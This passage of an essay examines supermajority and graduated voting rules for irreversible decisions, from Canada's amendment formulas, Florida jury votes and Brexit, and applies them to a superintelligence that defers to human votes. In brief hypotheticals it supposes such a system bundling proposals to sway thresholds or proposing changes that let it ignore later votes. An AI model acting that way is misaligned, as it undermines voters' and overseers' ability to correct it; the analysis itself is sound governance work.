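Several countries require more agreement for some constitutional changes than for others. Canada has one of the most detailed systems, with five amendment procedures in Part V of the Constitution Act, 1982 (Government of Canada, *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*).

| Procedure | Who must agree | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Parliament and all ten provincial legislatures | The monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court, these amendment rules |
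| General formula | Parliament and at least seven provinces with at least half the provinces' population | The Senate's powers, how senators get their seats, new provinces, anything not listed elsewhere |
| Affected provinces | Parliament and each province concerned | Boundaries between provinces, language rules within a province |
| Parliament alone | Parliament, by ordinary law | Other matters of federal government |
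| One province alone | The provincial legislature, by ordinary law | The province's own constitution |

The general formula, often called 7/50, lets any four provinces block an amendment, even the four Atlantic provinces, which together have about 6.5% of Canada's population. Ontario and Quebec, with just over 60%, can also block one together. When an amendment requires unanimity, Prince Edward Island can block it alone with about 0.4%.

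If an amendment takes powers or rights away from the provinces, a provincial legislature can keep its province out by objecting before the amendment takes effect. It can withdraw the objection and join at any later time, but a province that doesn't object in time cannot leave later. Staying out is therefore easier to reverse than joining. The schedule in the first section lowers the threshold for irreversible actions that have a way out. It should probably also specify how long the way out stays open.

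### How the Meech Lake Accord failed

Quebec's government had refused to agree to the 1982 constitution. In 1987, the prime minister and all ten provincial premiers negotiated the Meech Lake Accord to gain Quebec's agreement. The accord would have recognized Quebec as a "distinct society" and given every province a veto over more subjects, including Senate reform. Some parts needed only the general formula, but others, such as the changes to the amendment rules, needed every province's approval. The governments treated the accord as a single package, so all of it needed unanimity. Amendments under the general formula also lapse if they are not adopted within three years of the first legislature's approval. Quebec's legislature approved the accord first, on 23 June 1987, so the others had until 23 June 1990.

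During those three years, voters replaced the governments of New Brunswick, Manitoba and Newfoundland. Newfoundland's new government withdrew the province's approval, which the 1982 Act allows until an amendment takes effect. Manitoba's legislature could vote in time only if every member agreed to skip the usual procedure. Elijah Harper, a Cree member who objected that the accord ignored Indigenous peoples, refused. Manitoba never voted, Newfoundland cancelled its vote, and the accord lapsed even though eight provinces, with more than 90% of Canada's population, had approved it.

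Eight provinces would have been enough to pass some parts of the accord under the general formula. Those parts failed only because the governments had tied them to changes that needed all ten. Bundling measures like this is the opposite of splitting them. If the superintelligence combined a popular reversible measure with an unpopular permanent one in the same proposal, the higher threshold could defeat both. A graduated rule should specify when voters can demand separate votes.

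The unanimity requirement also helped people the negotiators had left out. Indigenous peoples had no province of their own and no formal veto, and Harper could stop the accord only because of Manitoba's procedural rules and the approaching deadline. But stopping it did not preserve the status quo, as support for independence rose sharply in Quebec afterwards.

### Which procedure the Senate needed

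Canada's federal government later asked the Supreme Court which procedure it would need for several changes to the Senate, whose members are appointed. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reference re Senate Reform (2014)*, the Court held that changing how senators are chosen or how long they serve requires the general formula, and that abolishing the Senate requires unanimity. Parliament alone could drop most of the old wealth and property requirements for senators, although one part of that change needed Quebec's consent.

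The elections the government proposed were only advisory. The prime minister would still have chosen the senators, and the text of the constitution would have stayed the same. But the Court looked at the likely effect. Senators who had won elections would have a popular mandate and might block the elected House of Commons, which would change what the Senate was for.

Abolishing the Senate needs unanimity, even though the general formula covers changes to the Senate's "powers", which might seem to include removing them all. According to vLex's *Reference Re Senate Reform*, the Court reasoned that abolition would fundamentally change Canada's constitutional structure, including the amendment procedures, in which the Senate has a role. That role is small, since the Commons can pass an amendment without the Senate after 180 days, but any change to the amendment rules needs unanimity.

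These rulings depended on how much a change would alter the federation. A law on advisory elections needed the agreement of seven provinces, even though Parliament could have repealed it a year after passing it.

### Article V and South Africa's 75%

The US Constitution sets one high threshold for amending almost any part of it. Under Article V, two thirds of each house of Congress normally proposes an amendment, and three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must ratify it. The thirteen smallest states, with about 4% of the population, can therefore block any amendment. *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) points out that Article V gives two provisions extra protection. No state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, and until 1808 nobody could amend certain provisions that protected slavery. The first protection came from a bargain at the founding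 between large and small states, and the second from one between states with and without slavery.

South Africa's 1996 constitution has three tiers of amendment rules. Most amendments need the support of two thirds of the National Assembly. Changes to the Bill of Rights also need the support of six of the nine provinces. Six provinces and 75% of the Assembly must approve any change to the founding values, which include human dignity, the rule of law and regular multi-party elections, or to the rule that protects those values.

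### Importance is a poor substitute for permanence

These constitutions set thresholds by subject, mostly for subjects that the founders thought important or had bargained over. People can usually undo an amendment by the same procedure they used to adopt it. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933. Because no vote could undo the probes, amendment rules offer only indirect evidence about permanent actions, though they show how people behave when a large majority is hard to assemble.

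A high threshold can also make an amendment harder to repeal, as in the voting models. If repeal requires all ten provinces to agree, one can block it even if the other nine regret the amendment.

A constitutional change can be harder to reverse than to make. In 2014, Ecuador's Constitutional Court allowed congress to remove presidential term limits through the easiest amendment procedure, partly because it reasoned that this expanded people's rights to choose leaders and seek re-election. Three years later, a new president wanted to restore the limits. Dixon and Landau report a credible threat that the court would demand a constituent assembly, the hardest procedure, because restoring the limits would restrict those same rights. He called a referendum before the court could rule, and voters restored the limits in 2018.

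### Tiers that protect the ability to change course

Dixon and Landau compare rigid constitutions, which protect democracy from temporary majorities but make errors and outdated provisions hard to fix, with flexible ones, which are easy to update but also easy to abuse. A moderate threshold for all amendments may have both faults, because it can be too high for technical corrections and too low to stop a government that wants to stay in power forever. They recommend making most provisions easy to amend and setting a higher threshold for a "democratic minimum core", the institutions and rights needed to keep elections competitive.

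Their criterion is close to permanence, though not identical to it. Courts, election authorities and a free press help voters find out that a decision was bad and remove the people who made it. A government that takes control of them can make its other decisions much harder to reverse. For a superintelligence that defers to human votes, the equivalent would be a proposal that changes who may vote or lets the system ignore later votes. Even if engineers could restore the old settings within an hour, the people who wanted them restored might no longer have the power to order it.

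Dixon and Landau would keep the number of tiers small, perhaps two, not counting the procedure for replacing the whole constitution, because putting too many subjects in the higher tier makes the constitution rigid again. They also doubt that a list of protected provisions is enough. A government that cannot amend the right to free speech can still put its allies in charge of media regulation, weaken the courts and then sue its critics for defamation. Each step may look acceptable, so they want judges to be able to assess the combined effect against a broader standard. That gives judges more discretion, but clear rules help when courts are under pressure, because opposition groups can rally people more easily around a one-term limit than around the "fundamental structure" of the state.

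They are especially wary of relying on large parliamentary majorities, because the difficulty of reaching one depends on the party system. In 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party won a little over half of the votes but more than two thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. South Africa's thresholds stayed the same, but the African National Congress's ability to meet them changed between elections. It won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, one short of two thirds. In 2004, it won 279, enough to pass ordinary amendments alone but 21 short of the 75% tier. By 2024, it had 159.

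Referendums have sometimes stopped leaders who could get amendments through a legislature. Voters in Venezuela in 2007 and Bolivia in 2016 rejected proposals that would have let their presidents stay in office longer. But Venezuela's president won a second referendum two years later with a narrower proposal to abolish term limits.

### Do higher thresholds mean fewer amendments?

In an influential 1994 comparison, the political scientist Donald Lutz gave each country's amendment procedure a difficulty score, adding points for every step, and compared the scores with the number of amendments a year. Constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often, and longer constitutions were amended more often. In a study of thirty national constitutions that Dixon and Landau cite, he also found that countries were more likely to replace a constitution entirely if it was very easy or very hard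 to amend. A much larger study by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found the same pattern.

By contrast, Ginsburg and Melton argued in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) that a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes about whether amendments are desirable, matters more than its amendment rules. They had no direct measure of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution. They then ran a regression to estimate how much each of several factors contributed to how often countries amended their constitutions. The factors included the vote threshold, the number of bodies that had to approve, whether several parliamentary sessions had to vote, and the constitution's length and age.

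According to a critical book chapter, *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, culture was the only significant factor in that regression. Higher thresholds were even associated with more amendments, and the number of approving bodies was the only procedural rule that had the expected effect.

The chapter disputes this result. Most of the democracies it examines kept the same or nearly the same amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions. If a country amends both constitutions at a similar rate, the cause may be the unchanged rules rather than a lasting culture. Including the earlier amendment rate in a regression can also hide the effect of the rules. The chapter shows this with simulated data in which three rules have true effects of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and the earlier rate has an effect of 0.8. With 100 simulated cases, the regression estimates the effects of the rules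 at about −0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the effect of the earlier rate at almost 1.

The simulation shows that this method can miss real effects, but not that it did so for actual constitutions. The American case still gives the chapter's objection some support. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that, on Ginsburg and Melton's measure, the United States has a "fossilized" culture because nobody ever amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states, so the lack of amendments is weak evidence of what Americans thought of amending. They got around the unanimity rule by writing a new constitution that needed only nine states to bring it into force.

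A world electorate could not use this research to choose between two thirds and 90%. The studies reach different conclusions about whether thresholds affect the amendment rate at all, and a low rate would not prove that a rule had blocked the right proposals. The finding about replacement seems more useful, because it suggests that people may abandon the schedule altogether if its thresholds are so high that almost nothing passes.

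### Twelve jurors and an execution

A country can reverse a constitutional amendment, but an execution cannot be undone. Most American states with the death penalty require a unanimous jury vote to recommend it. Florida and Alabama are the exceptions, according to the ABA Journal's *Nonunanimous death penalty verdicts upheld by Florida Supreme Court*. Alabama requires ten of the twelve jurors to agree, and Florida has required eight since 2023.

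Jurors in Florida vote on death or life in prison only after two unanimous decisions. They must first agree that the defendant is guilty, and then that there was at least one aggravating factor, such as exceptional cruelty. If at least eight jurors then vote for death, the judge can impose it.

The main argument for unanimity is that death differs in kind from other punishments, so the decision needs to be more reliable. The US Supreme Court has said something similar since the 1970s, but has not concluded that the sentencing vote must be unanimous. Unanimity may also improve the discussion, because eight jurors who favor death cannot ignore the other four, as they can when eight votes are enough. A juror who voted to convict may still have a small doubt about guilt, which can be a good reason to choose prison. The ACLU of Florida's *Jackson v. Florida* adds the legal argument that Florida's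 law violates the Sixth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect jury trial, forbid cruel and unusual punishment and guarantee due process.

An example with invented percentages shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose that jurors vote independently, and that each has a 70% chance of voting for death if the defendant is innocent but wrongly convicted, and a 90% chance if the defendant is guilty.

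| Votes needed for death | Chance of a death recommendation if innocent | Chance if guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | 72% | Over 99% |
| 10 of 12 | 25% | 89% |
| 12 of 12 | 1% | 28% |

Requiring unanimity almost removes the danger to innocent defendants, but it also blocks most death sentences for the guilty. Someone who thinks executing an innocent person is far worse than imprisoning a murderer for life will accept that tradeoff. A court can still release a prisoner wrongly sentenced to life, though it cannot give back the lost years. Supporters of Florida's law can reply that a life sentence for a mass murderer is final too, because the state doesn't get a second chance to ask for death. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how bad each mistake is.

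Like any high threshold, unanimity does little to prevent a shared mistake, such as twelve jurors all believing a witness who lies. About 200 people sentenced to death in the United States since 1973 have later been exonerated, nearly all of them after a unanimous jury had found them guilty. They survived because executions usually happen many years after sentencing, which gave lawyers time to find new evidence or expose false testimony. This supports requiring delay at least as much as it supports requiring a high threshold.

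Evidence on the sentencing vote is thinner. The Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that collects data on capital punishment, has found that roughly nine in ten Florida exonerations with a known vote involved a split jury or a judge who overruled a jury's recommendation of a life sentence. But split juries were also very common in Florida. If 80% of all death sentences came from such cases, about 80% of exonerations would too, even if the vote were unrelated to innocence. With only a few dozen exonerations, chance could explain the difference between 80% and 90%. The figures fit the idea that dissenting jurors notice weak cases, but they don't establish it.

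### How Florida's threshold fell

For decades, a simple majority of jurors could recommend a death sentence in Florida, according to WPTV's *Florida Supreme Court upholds death sentences by nonunanimous juries*. In 2016, the US Supreme Court struck down the state's system because it left too much of the decision to judges. Florida's legislature then required ten votes. The state supreme court said the vote should be unanimous, and the legislature complied in 2017. Three years later, after Governor Ron DeSantis appointed new judges, the state court reversed its ruling on unanimity.

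In 2022, a jury voted nine to three for the death penalty for the man who murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, and he received a life sentence. The next year, the Florida legislature lowered the number of votes needed for a death sentence to eight. WLRN's *Florida Supreme Court rejects challenges to death penalty law* (2025) connects that change to the Parkland case. Nine votes would have been enough under the new rule, but not under an earlier one that required ten. Florida has also extended the death penalty to some child rape convictions, so it widened the use of an irreversible punishment while lowering the agreement needed to impose it.

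Michael James Jackson's case went through most of these changes. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Michael James Jackson vs. State of Florida* (2025) records that he and three others buried a couple alive in 2005, and that his jury recommended death by eight votes to four. A court threw out his death sentences in 2017, when Florida required unanimity. He was sentenced to death again under the 2023 law, and the state supreme court upheld the sentences in December 2025. News From The States reports that one judge, Jorge Labarga, agreed with the result out of respect for precedent but called the state "the absolute outlier". The court refused to rehear the case in April 2026, and Jackson's lawyers then asked the US Supreme Court for more time.

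Florida's unanimity law lasted six years. It was an ordinary statute, so a simple majority of legislators could repeal it once the court no longer prevented them. Canada's unanimity list has lasted since 1982 because changing it also takes unanimity, a requirement that helped defeat the Meech Lake Accord. The Government of Canada's *Act respecting constitutional amendments (regional veto)* describes a weaker protection, a law that makes Parliament meet an extra condition before some amendments under the general formula can go ahead. A later Parliament could repeal that law by simple majority because it is also an ordinary statute.

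A world electorate would face the same problem when a popular proposal failed. If a simple majority can amend the schedule, the 78% who want to launch the probes can lower the threshold and then approve the launch.

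## What independence and membership referendums show

People who vote to leave a country or an international union usually can't return without somebody else's consent, so these votes are closer to permanent than most constitutional amendments. The table compares three such votes with Scotland's 1979 vote on devolution, which some MPs called irreversible. The counts for Quebec and Montenegro come from Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty* and from OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Montenegro Referendum on State-Status* (2006), a report by international election observers.

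| Vote | Rule | Votes for change | Turnout | Share of electorate for change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland 1979 | Majority, and 40% of the electorate | 51.6% | 63.7% | 32.9% | Blocked |
| Quebec 1995 | Simple majority | 49.4% | 93.5% | 45.4% | Failed |
| Montenegro 2006 | 55% of votes, and 50% turnout | 55.5% | 86.5% | 47.6% | Passed |
| United Kingdom 2016 | Simple majority | 51.9% | 72.2% | 37.4% | Passed |

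If the votes had stayed the same, Scotland would have won its assembly under a simple majority rule, and the UK would have stayed in the European Union under either Scotland's rule or Montenegro's. Only Montenegro's Yes vote satisfied every rule in the table, and none of the four reached two thirds. Quebec's losing side had the support of a larger share of the electorate than Britain's winning side, because turnout was much higher in Quebec.

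But the votes would probably have been different with a different threshold. Campaigners plan for the threshold they face, and someone protesting against the government can vote for change more safely when change needs 60%. The four cases also cannot show that a higher threshold leads to better decisions, since nobody knows how the other result would have turned out. They are better evidence of why politicians choose a threshold and what the losers do afterwards.

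### Scotland's 40% rule

George Cunningham, a Labour MP who opposed devolution, proposed the 40% rule in January 1978 against his government's wishes. It passed by 166 votes to 151 with the support of 35 Labour rebels, 29 of whom represented English constituencies, according to the Bennett School (2018), a public policy institute in Cambridge. Three weeks later, the government backed an attempt to delete the rule and lost by 298 votes to 243.

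That second debate, recorded in Hansard, includes an early version of the argument for a graduated rule. Critics pointed out that many MPs, including Cunningham, had won their seats with the support of less than 40% of their electorates. Colin Phipps replied that electing an MP is not an irreversible constitutional change. Iain Sproat said that voters can reverse a general election within five years, whereas a referendum is "for ever". His example was the 1975 referendum on the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, though British voters did reverse that result 41 years later.

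Cunningham thought devolution needed such a test because its supporters hardly defended it on its merits. They said that Scotland's demand for it was irresistible, so he felt entitled to check that claim. He did not rely on permanence, and he accepted that other constitutional changes might not need the same test. On his reasoning, the threshold should depend on the argument for a proposal as well as on its effects. If the only reason to launch the probes were that humanity overwhelmingly wanted to, a 51% vote would show that reason to be false.

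Robin Cook, another Labour MP, preferred a threshold of one third of the electorate. He called that a backstop against a very low turnout, and called 40% a hurdle. The Yes vote fell about 268,000 votes short of 40% and about 18,000 short of one third, so Cook's threshold would also have blocked devolution. A poll the previous April had shown Yes 36 points ahead, but a poll in the last days of the campaign showed the two sides level.

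Bruce Millan, the Scottish Secretary, confirmed in Hansard (1979) that the 40% target applied only to Yes votes. The No side had the support of 31% of the electorate, so it would have missed the target too.

Missing the target obliged the government to put a repeal order before parliament, which could reject it and let devolution proceed. One supporter of the rule had said he would vote against repeal if Yes won two to one with just under 40% of the electorate. The actual result was much closer, and the government proposed talks with the other parties, to finish by the end of April (Hansard, 1979). The Scottish National Party wanted devolution to go ahead regardless. The government then lost a confidence vote and a general election, and its Conservative successor had the Act repealed in June.

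Many supporters of devolution never accepted that they had lost, and they kept campaigning. In 1997, a new government held another referendum and required only a simple majority. The Scottish Parliament's *The path to devolution* gives the results as 74.3% for a parliament and 63.5% for letting it vary taxes, on a turnout of about 60%. Nearly 45% of the electorate had voted for the parliament but only 38% for the tax powers, so the 1979 rule would have blocked them.

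A defender of high thresholds can say that waiting 18 years produced much wider agreement. But support can also grow after a narrow Yes. Wales approved its own assembly in 1997 with 50.3% of the vote, or about a quarter of the electorate. In 2011, 63.5% of those who voted chose to give it more power.

### Quebec's "clear majority"

Quebec's government first asked voters about sovereignty in 1980, when it sought a mandate to negotiate a new agreement with Canada. About 40% voted Yes, according to Élections Québec. In 1995, the government asked whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership. It was able to ask voters again 15 years after they said No, but a Yes in 1995 might have been final.

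The province held the vote under its own Referendum Act and treated any majority as enough, although the federal government never agreed to be bound by a narrow Yes. The No side won by 54,288 votes out of 4.67 million, so 27,145 No voters could have changed the result by switching sides. Officials rejected 86,501 ballots, more than the margin, and The Canadian Encyclopedia describes considerable controversy over the count. Quebec's premier, Jacques Parizeau, blamed money and ethnic voters for the defeat and announced his resignation. His party's government accepted the loss and did not declare independence, but it did not accept that the question was closed.

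The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave on its own. In the 1998 Secession Reference, the Court said Quebec could not, under either Canadian or international law. But it also said that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for secession on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The Court left politicians to decide what counts as clear. Even a very large Yes vote would only start negotiations, so people would have time to reconsider before secession, which would be hard to undo.

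Parliament responded in 2000 with the Clarity Act, which doesn't set a number either. Under the Act, the House of Commons first decides whether the question is clear. After a Yes vote, it decides whether the majority is clear, considering the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant. The federal government may not negotiate secession unless the House finds both clear.

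There are good reasons for the federal law not to set a required percentage. If it required 60% and Yes won 59.99%, the future of the country could depend on a few hundred disputed ballots. MPs also could not give more weight to 58% on a 94% turnout than to 61% on a 50% turnout. But without a set percentage, MPs decide what was required after they know the result, and most of them represent people outside Quebec. Quebec's legislature responded by passing its own law, under which 50% plus one vote is enough. If 53% voted Yes, Quebec could declare that Yes had won under its law while the Commons found the majority unclear under the federal one.

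A superintelligence that defers to humans and is told to wait for "a clear majority" would need to know who decides whether a majority is clear. The phrase "strong public buy-in" in the Statement on Superintelligence has the same problem.

### Montenegro's 55%

Serbia and Montenegro formed a loose union in 2002, and its constitution banned independence referendums for three years. When the ban ended, Montenegro's government wanted a simple majority to decide the referendum, and the opposition, which supported the union, wanted a higher threshold. A European Union envoy, Miroslav Lajčák, brokered a deal that required 55% of the valid votes and a turnout of at least 50%.

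OSCE/ODIHR found that Montenegro's parties agreed that independence should need more than a simple majority. The threshold also gave opponents a realistic chance of winning, which discouraged a boycott. Opponents voted and lost, but if they had all stayed at home, the turnout rule would have voided the referendum, because Yes voters made up only 47.6% of registered voters.

Yes received 230,711 votes, 2,095 more than it needed. Under a simple majority rule, it would have won by 45,757. The higher threshold turned a fairly comfortable win into a very close one, which made small disputes much more important. Officials had added more than 21,000 names to the voter register during the public inspection period, about ten times the 2,095-vote margin but far fewer than 45,757.

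RFE/RL's *Complete Vote Count Confirms Montenegro Independence* (2006) reported that pro-union parties demanded a recount. They filed about 210 complaints, mostly claiming that people who lived abroad had voted illegally. The observers found no evidence to support those claims, and the referendum commission rejected every complaint, using its chairman's casting vote. Pro-union MPs stayed away when parliament declared independence on 3 June. But nobody appealed to the Constitutional Court before the deadline, and Serbia's president accepted the result.

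In 2005, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found that a simple majority with a 50% turnout quorum in Montenegro would not conflict with international standards, but it urged the two sides to agree on the majority required. Its 2022 code on referendums allows both Montenegro's threshold of 55% of votes and Scotland's of 40% of the electorate for such a fundamental question, but advises against turnout quorums like Montenegro's.

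Both sides agreed to Montenegro's threshold before the campaign, which was not true of Scotland's. This agreement probably did more to make the result acceptable than the number itself. If Yes had won 53%, though, a majority of voters would have had to stay in a union they had just voted to leave, and the agreement might not have survived.

### Whether Brexit should have needed more than half

In the 1978 debate, Cook complained that Britain was holding referendums without settling their ground rules. He warned that MPs who allowed a simple majority for devolution would find it hard to ask for a larger one if Scotland voted on independence. The rules stayed unsettled, and a commission on referendums in the 1990s took no side on thresholds, according to Hansard (1997). Scotland's 2014 independence referendum was decided by simple majority.

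Parliament set no threshold for the 2016 referendum on EU membership either. The referendum was legally advisory, though the government had promised to carry out the result. In 2015, the Scottish National Party proposed requiring Leave to win in each of the UK's four nations, and the government rejected the idea. Leave won in England and Wales but lost in Scotland and Northern Ireland, so the UK would have stayed in the EU under that rule.

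A month before the vote, a Leave supporter who expected to lose started a petition for a second referendum if the winning side got less than 60% on a turnout below 75%. After Leave won, more than four million people signed it, presumably most of them Remain supporters. The petition's creator complained that Remain supporters had hijacked it. Like Nigel Farage's remark about "unfinished business", this suggests that people's views on thresholds depend heavily on which side they expect to win.

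People who think Leave should have needed a supermajority in the 2016 Brexit referendum make two main arguments. First, as Moldovanu and Rosar note, many people believed that leaving would last for a generation or more, while a vote to remain would have left the question open. Second, the margin was narrow. About 635,000 people, 1.9% of voters, could have reversed the result by switching sides, so a vote in a different month might have gone the other way. Leave voters also disagreed about what should replace membership, and possibly no particular replacement had majority support.

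Like Schwartzberg, opponents of a supermajority answer that votes should count equally. They add that Britain joined what is now the EU in 1973 without a referendum and confirmed its membership in a 1975 referendum that required only a simple majority, so it would be unfair to make leaving harder than joining. The EU also gained powers between 1975 and the 2016 referendum, so many Leave voters did not see remaining as keeping things the same.

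The Conservative MP Maurice Macmillan had pointed out a further difficulty in the 1978 debate. Britain was already a member when it voted in 1975, so the people who wanted to leave would have had to meet any threshold that protected the status quo. If the government had held the referendum before Britain joined, the people who wanted to join would have had to meet it. Whoever chooses the date of a vote can therefore choose which side such a threshold favours.

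The permanence argument is a good reason for more caution than one simple-majority vote provides, but it does not require giving Remain votes extra weight. A second vote, held after the terms of departure were known, would have tested whether support had lasted and whether a majority wanted to leave on those terms. Campaigners demanded such a vote in 2018 and 2019. Many Leave supporters saw it as an attempt to cancel the first vote before anyone had carried it out. They had reason to be suspicious, because nobody had announced a second vote in advance. A two-vote rule would have to be in place before the first vote.

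The losers' response was mixed. Most MPs had supported Remain, but in February 2017 they voted by 498 to 114 to let the government start the process of leaving. Other Remain supporters tried to stop or soften Brexit until the Conservatives won the 2019 election, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

### How permanent Brexit has been

A decision is legally reversible if a procedure exists for undoing it. It is practically reversible if people could complete that procedure with a reasonable amount of time, money and effort. Brexit was legally easy to reverse until the day Britain left, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2018 that Britain could withdraw its notice to leave without the other members' consent, and a simple majority of MPs could have authorized that. Now that Britain has left, it would have to apply to rejoin like any other country, and all 27 members would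 have to agree.

Brexit became hard to reverse when the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, three and a half years after the referendum. Undoing it had required a simple majority in the UK Parliament, but now required the unanimous consent of 27 governments. A graduated rule could have allowed a simple majority to start negotiations and required a larger one to leave on the agreed terms.

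British opinion has since turned against Brexit. In mid-2025 YouGov polling, about 56% of people said leaving had been wrong and 31% said it had been right. About 54% supported rejoining, but only 36% did if Britain had to give up its old exemptions, such as the right to stay out of the euro. Britain may be unable to get back the membership it had, and majority support for rejoining could disappear once the terms were clear. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after ruling out rejoining even the EU's single market. Britain has reversed smaller parts of Brexit, rejoining the EU's Horizon research programme in 2024 and agreeing to rejoin its Erasmus+ student exchanges from 2027.

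These polls don't prove that a supermajority rule would have been right in 2016, because people might also have come to regret a narrow vote to remain. In 1975, 67% voted to stay in, just over two thirds, but voters reversed that decision in 2016.

Under the schedule in the first section, Brexit probably counts as costly to reverse, because Britain could plausibly rejoin within fifty years but not within five. In that category, Leave would have needed two thirds of the votes and would have lost easily. In 2016, someone who looked only at the law could have called Brexit reversible, because the EU treaty lets a country that leaves apply to rejoin.

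The law can also make a decision look easier to undo than it is. The British parliament could abolish the Scottish Parliament by simple majority. A 2016 Act says that only a referendum in Scotland can authorize this, but the British parliament could repeal that Act. Few MPs would dare to try, because 74% of Scottish voters backed creating the Scottish Parliament and Scotland has had more than two decades of self-government.

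## Whether an action's reversibility can be known in advance

Brexit turned out to be harder to undo than the EU treaty suggested, and it was a fairly familiar kind of decision. A superintelligence might propose actions that nobody has tried, and someone would have to say before each vote whether the action could be undone.

Part of the trouble is that "irreversible" has several meanings. In *Irreversibility* (2010), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forwards. The schedule therefore covers only an action's main effects. Sunstein's earlier *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) describes two narrower meanings. Environmental economists are concerned with losing flexibility, which is the idea behind option value, while environmental ethicists are concerned with losses that differ in kind from others,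 such as the extinction of a species. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) adds that a loss can be irreparable even when people can do something about it, because what they can do is not enough, or because outsiders can never know whether it is enough.

A usable definition therefore needs a baseline to return to and a judgement about which differences matter, as well as limits on time and cost. Forecasters can rarely say for certain whether an action meets it, but they could estimate

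P(T, C) is the probability that the world gets close enough to the baseline within time T, at a cost of at most C.

Suppose the superintelligence proposes a gene drive that would stop mosquitoes from carrying the malaria parasite. A gene drive copies itself, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. A fairly small release can therefore spread it through a wild population. If people changed their minds, engineers could try to overwrite the first drive by releasing a second. The probabilities below are invented.

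| Time allowed for the return | Up to the cost of the release | Up to 10 times the cost | Up to 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| 50 years | 30% | 75% | 95% |

The drive is clearly not reversible under the schedule, because the chance of undoing it within five years at the original cost is only 5%. It has a 75% chance of meeting the test for "costly to reverse", but the schedule doesn't specify whether that is enough. If a 70% chance is enough, the drive needs two thirds of the votes. If 90% is required, the drive counts as irreversible and needs unanimity, because mosquitoes cross borders and no country can opt out. Raising the cost limit to 100 times the original price would lower the requirement to two thirds again.

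Whether the change can be undone also depends on how close to the original state is close enough. The second drive would probably leave some engineered DNA behind, which someone who wants the old ecology back could accept but someone who wants the original genome could not. It also depends on when people decide to reverse the change. In the first month, the altered mosquitoes might all be on one island, where insecticide could kill them. Three years later, they might be in a dozen countries. A forecast should therefore give separate probabilities of reversal for early and late decisions.

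Some introduced species have been removed and others have not. Coypu, large South American rodents, escaped from English fur farms in the 1930s, and a trapping campaign in the 1980s removed them in about eight years. Scientists released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane, and Australia now has perhaps 200 million of them. In the 1930s, people would probably have struggled to predict which of the two species could be removed.

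### Four ways to be wrong

Forecasters may not know all the physical effects. The gene drive could spread to a related species, or the parasite could evolve to get around it, and either would make the true probability of going back lower than the estimate. Laboratory work and small trials reduce this kind of error better than other kinds.

They may also underestimate how much people will come to depend on the change. After twenty years without malaria, people would have lost the partial immunity that repeated infection gives, clinics would have closed, and towns would have grown in places that used to be dangerous. Bringing back the old mosquitoes could be biologically easy and still kill a great many people. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found the same problem on a small scale with software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with digital tools. They let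 an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of another person, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight such tests, this brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Any estimate of the harm from reversing a change should therefore include the loss of what people have since built on it.

Preferences can change as well. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people could reverse an action, but only a 10% chance that they would want to after living with the result. The chance that they would reverse it is then 9%. Whether this is a problem depends on why they changed their minds. If they have learned that life without malaria is better, they lose nothing by keeping the gene drive. If the action was a drug that made everybody content with whatever happened, the option to stop taking it is worth very little. It seems best to report the two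 probabilities separately, because the combined figure would be 9% in both cases.

The hardest errors to correct involve people who exist only because of the action. Ending malaria would change who survives, who meets whom and when they have children, so after fifty years many of the people alive would not otherwise have been born. Bringing back the mosquitoes would not restore the old population, and nobody should want it to. P(T, C) can also be badly misleading for digital minds. If the superintelligence creates a billion conscious digital people, an operator could delete them within a minute for almost nothing. P(T, C) would then be close to 100%, but the deletion would be mass killing, so it can't count as reversing the action.

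If every new person made an action irreversible, almost all policies would be irreversible, because even a new bus timetable changes who meets whom and eventually who is born. A classifier would need to separate actions that create people on purpose, or in new forms, from those that only change which people are born in the ordinary way, and reasonable people will disagree about cases in between.

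### What a superintelligence changes

A superintelligence could probably predict physical effects much better than human experts can. It could also repair more, which raises P(T, C) for nearly every action, and design proposals that are easier to undo, such as a gene drive that loses a component in each generation and dies out. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change halfway through a task, suggests that this last ability matters most. It argues that designers can make incompatible actions easier to undo only by changing the tools, not by improving the planner or the underlying model. Designers could, for example, make actions reversible by default or leave the permanent steps until later.

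If only the superintelligence can repair the effects of an action, the repair depends on the system still being available and trusted. Suppose people have a 95% chance of reversing an action with its help and a 10% chance without it. If there is a 20% chance that the system is unavailable or no longer trusted when they need it, the overall chance of reversal is 78%. People may be especially likely to want a reversal when they have stopped trusting the system that proposed the action, so whoever classifies the action should also publish the chance of reversing it without the system's help.

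Good prediction does not always help either. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube around a table. In the harder settings, the cube starts near the edge and is already sliding outwards. The paper's detector was very good at predicting falls. Yet in one of those settings the cube ended up out of reach in 95% of runs, with or without the detector and even with perfect warnings from the simulator, because the arm couldn't get in front of the cube to stop it.

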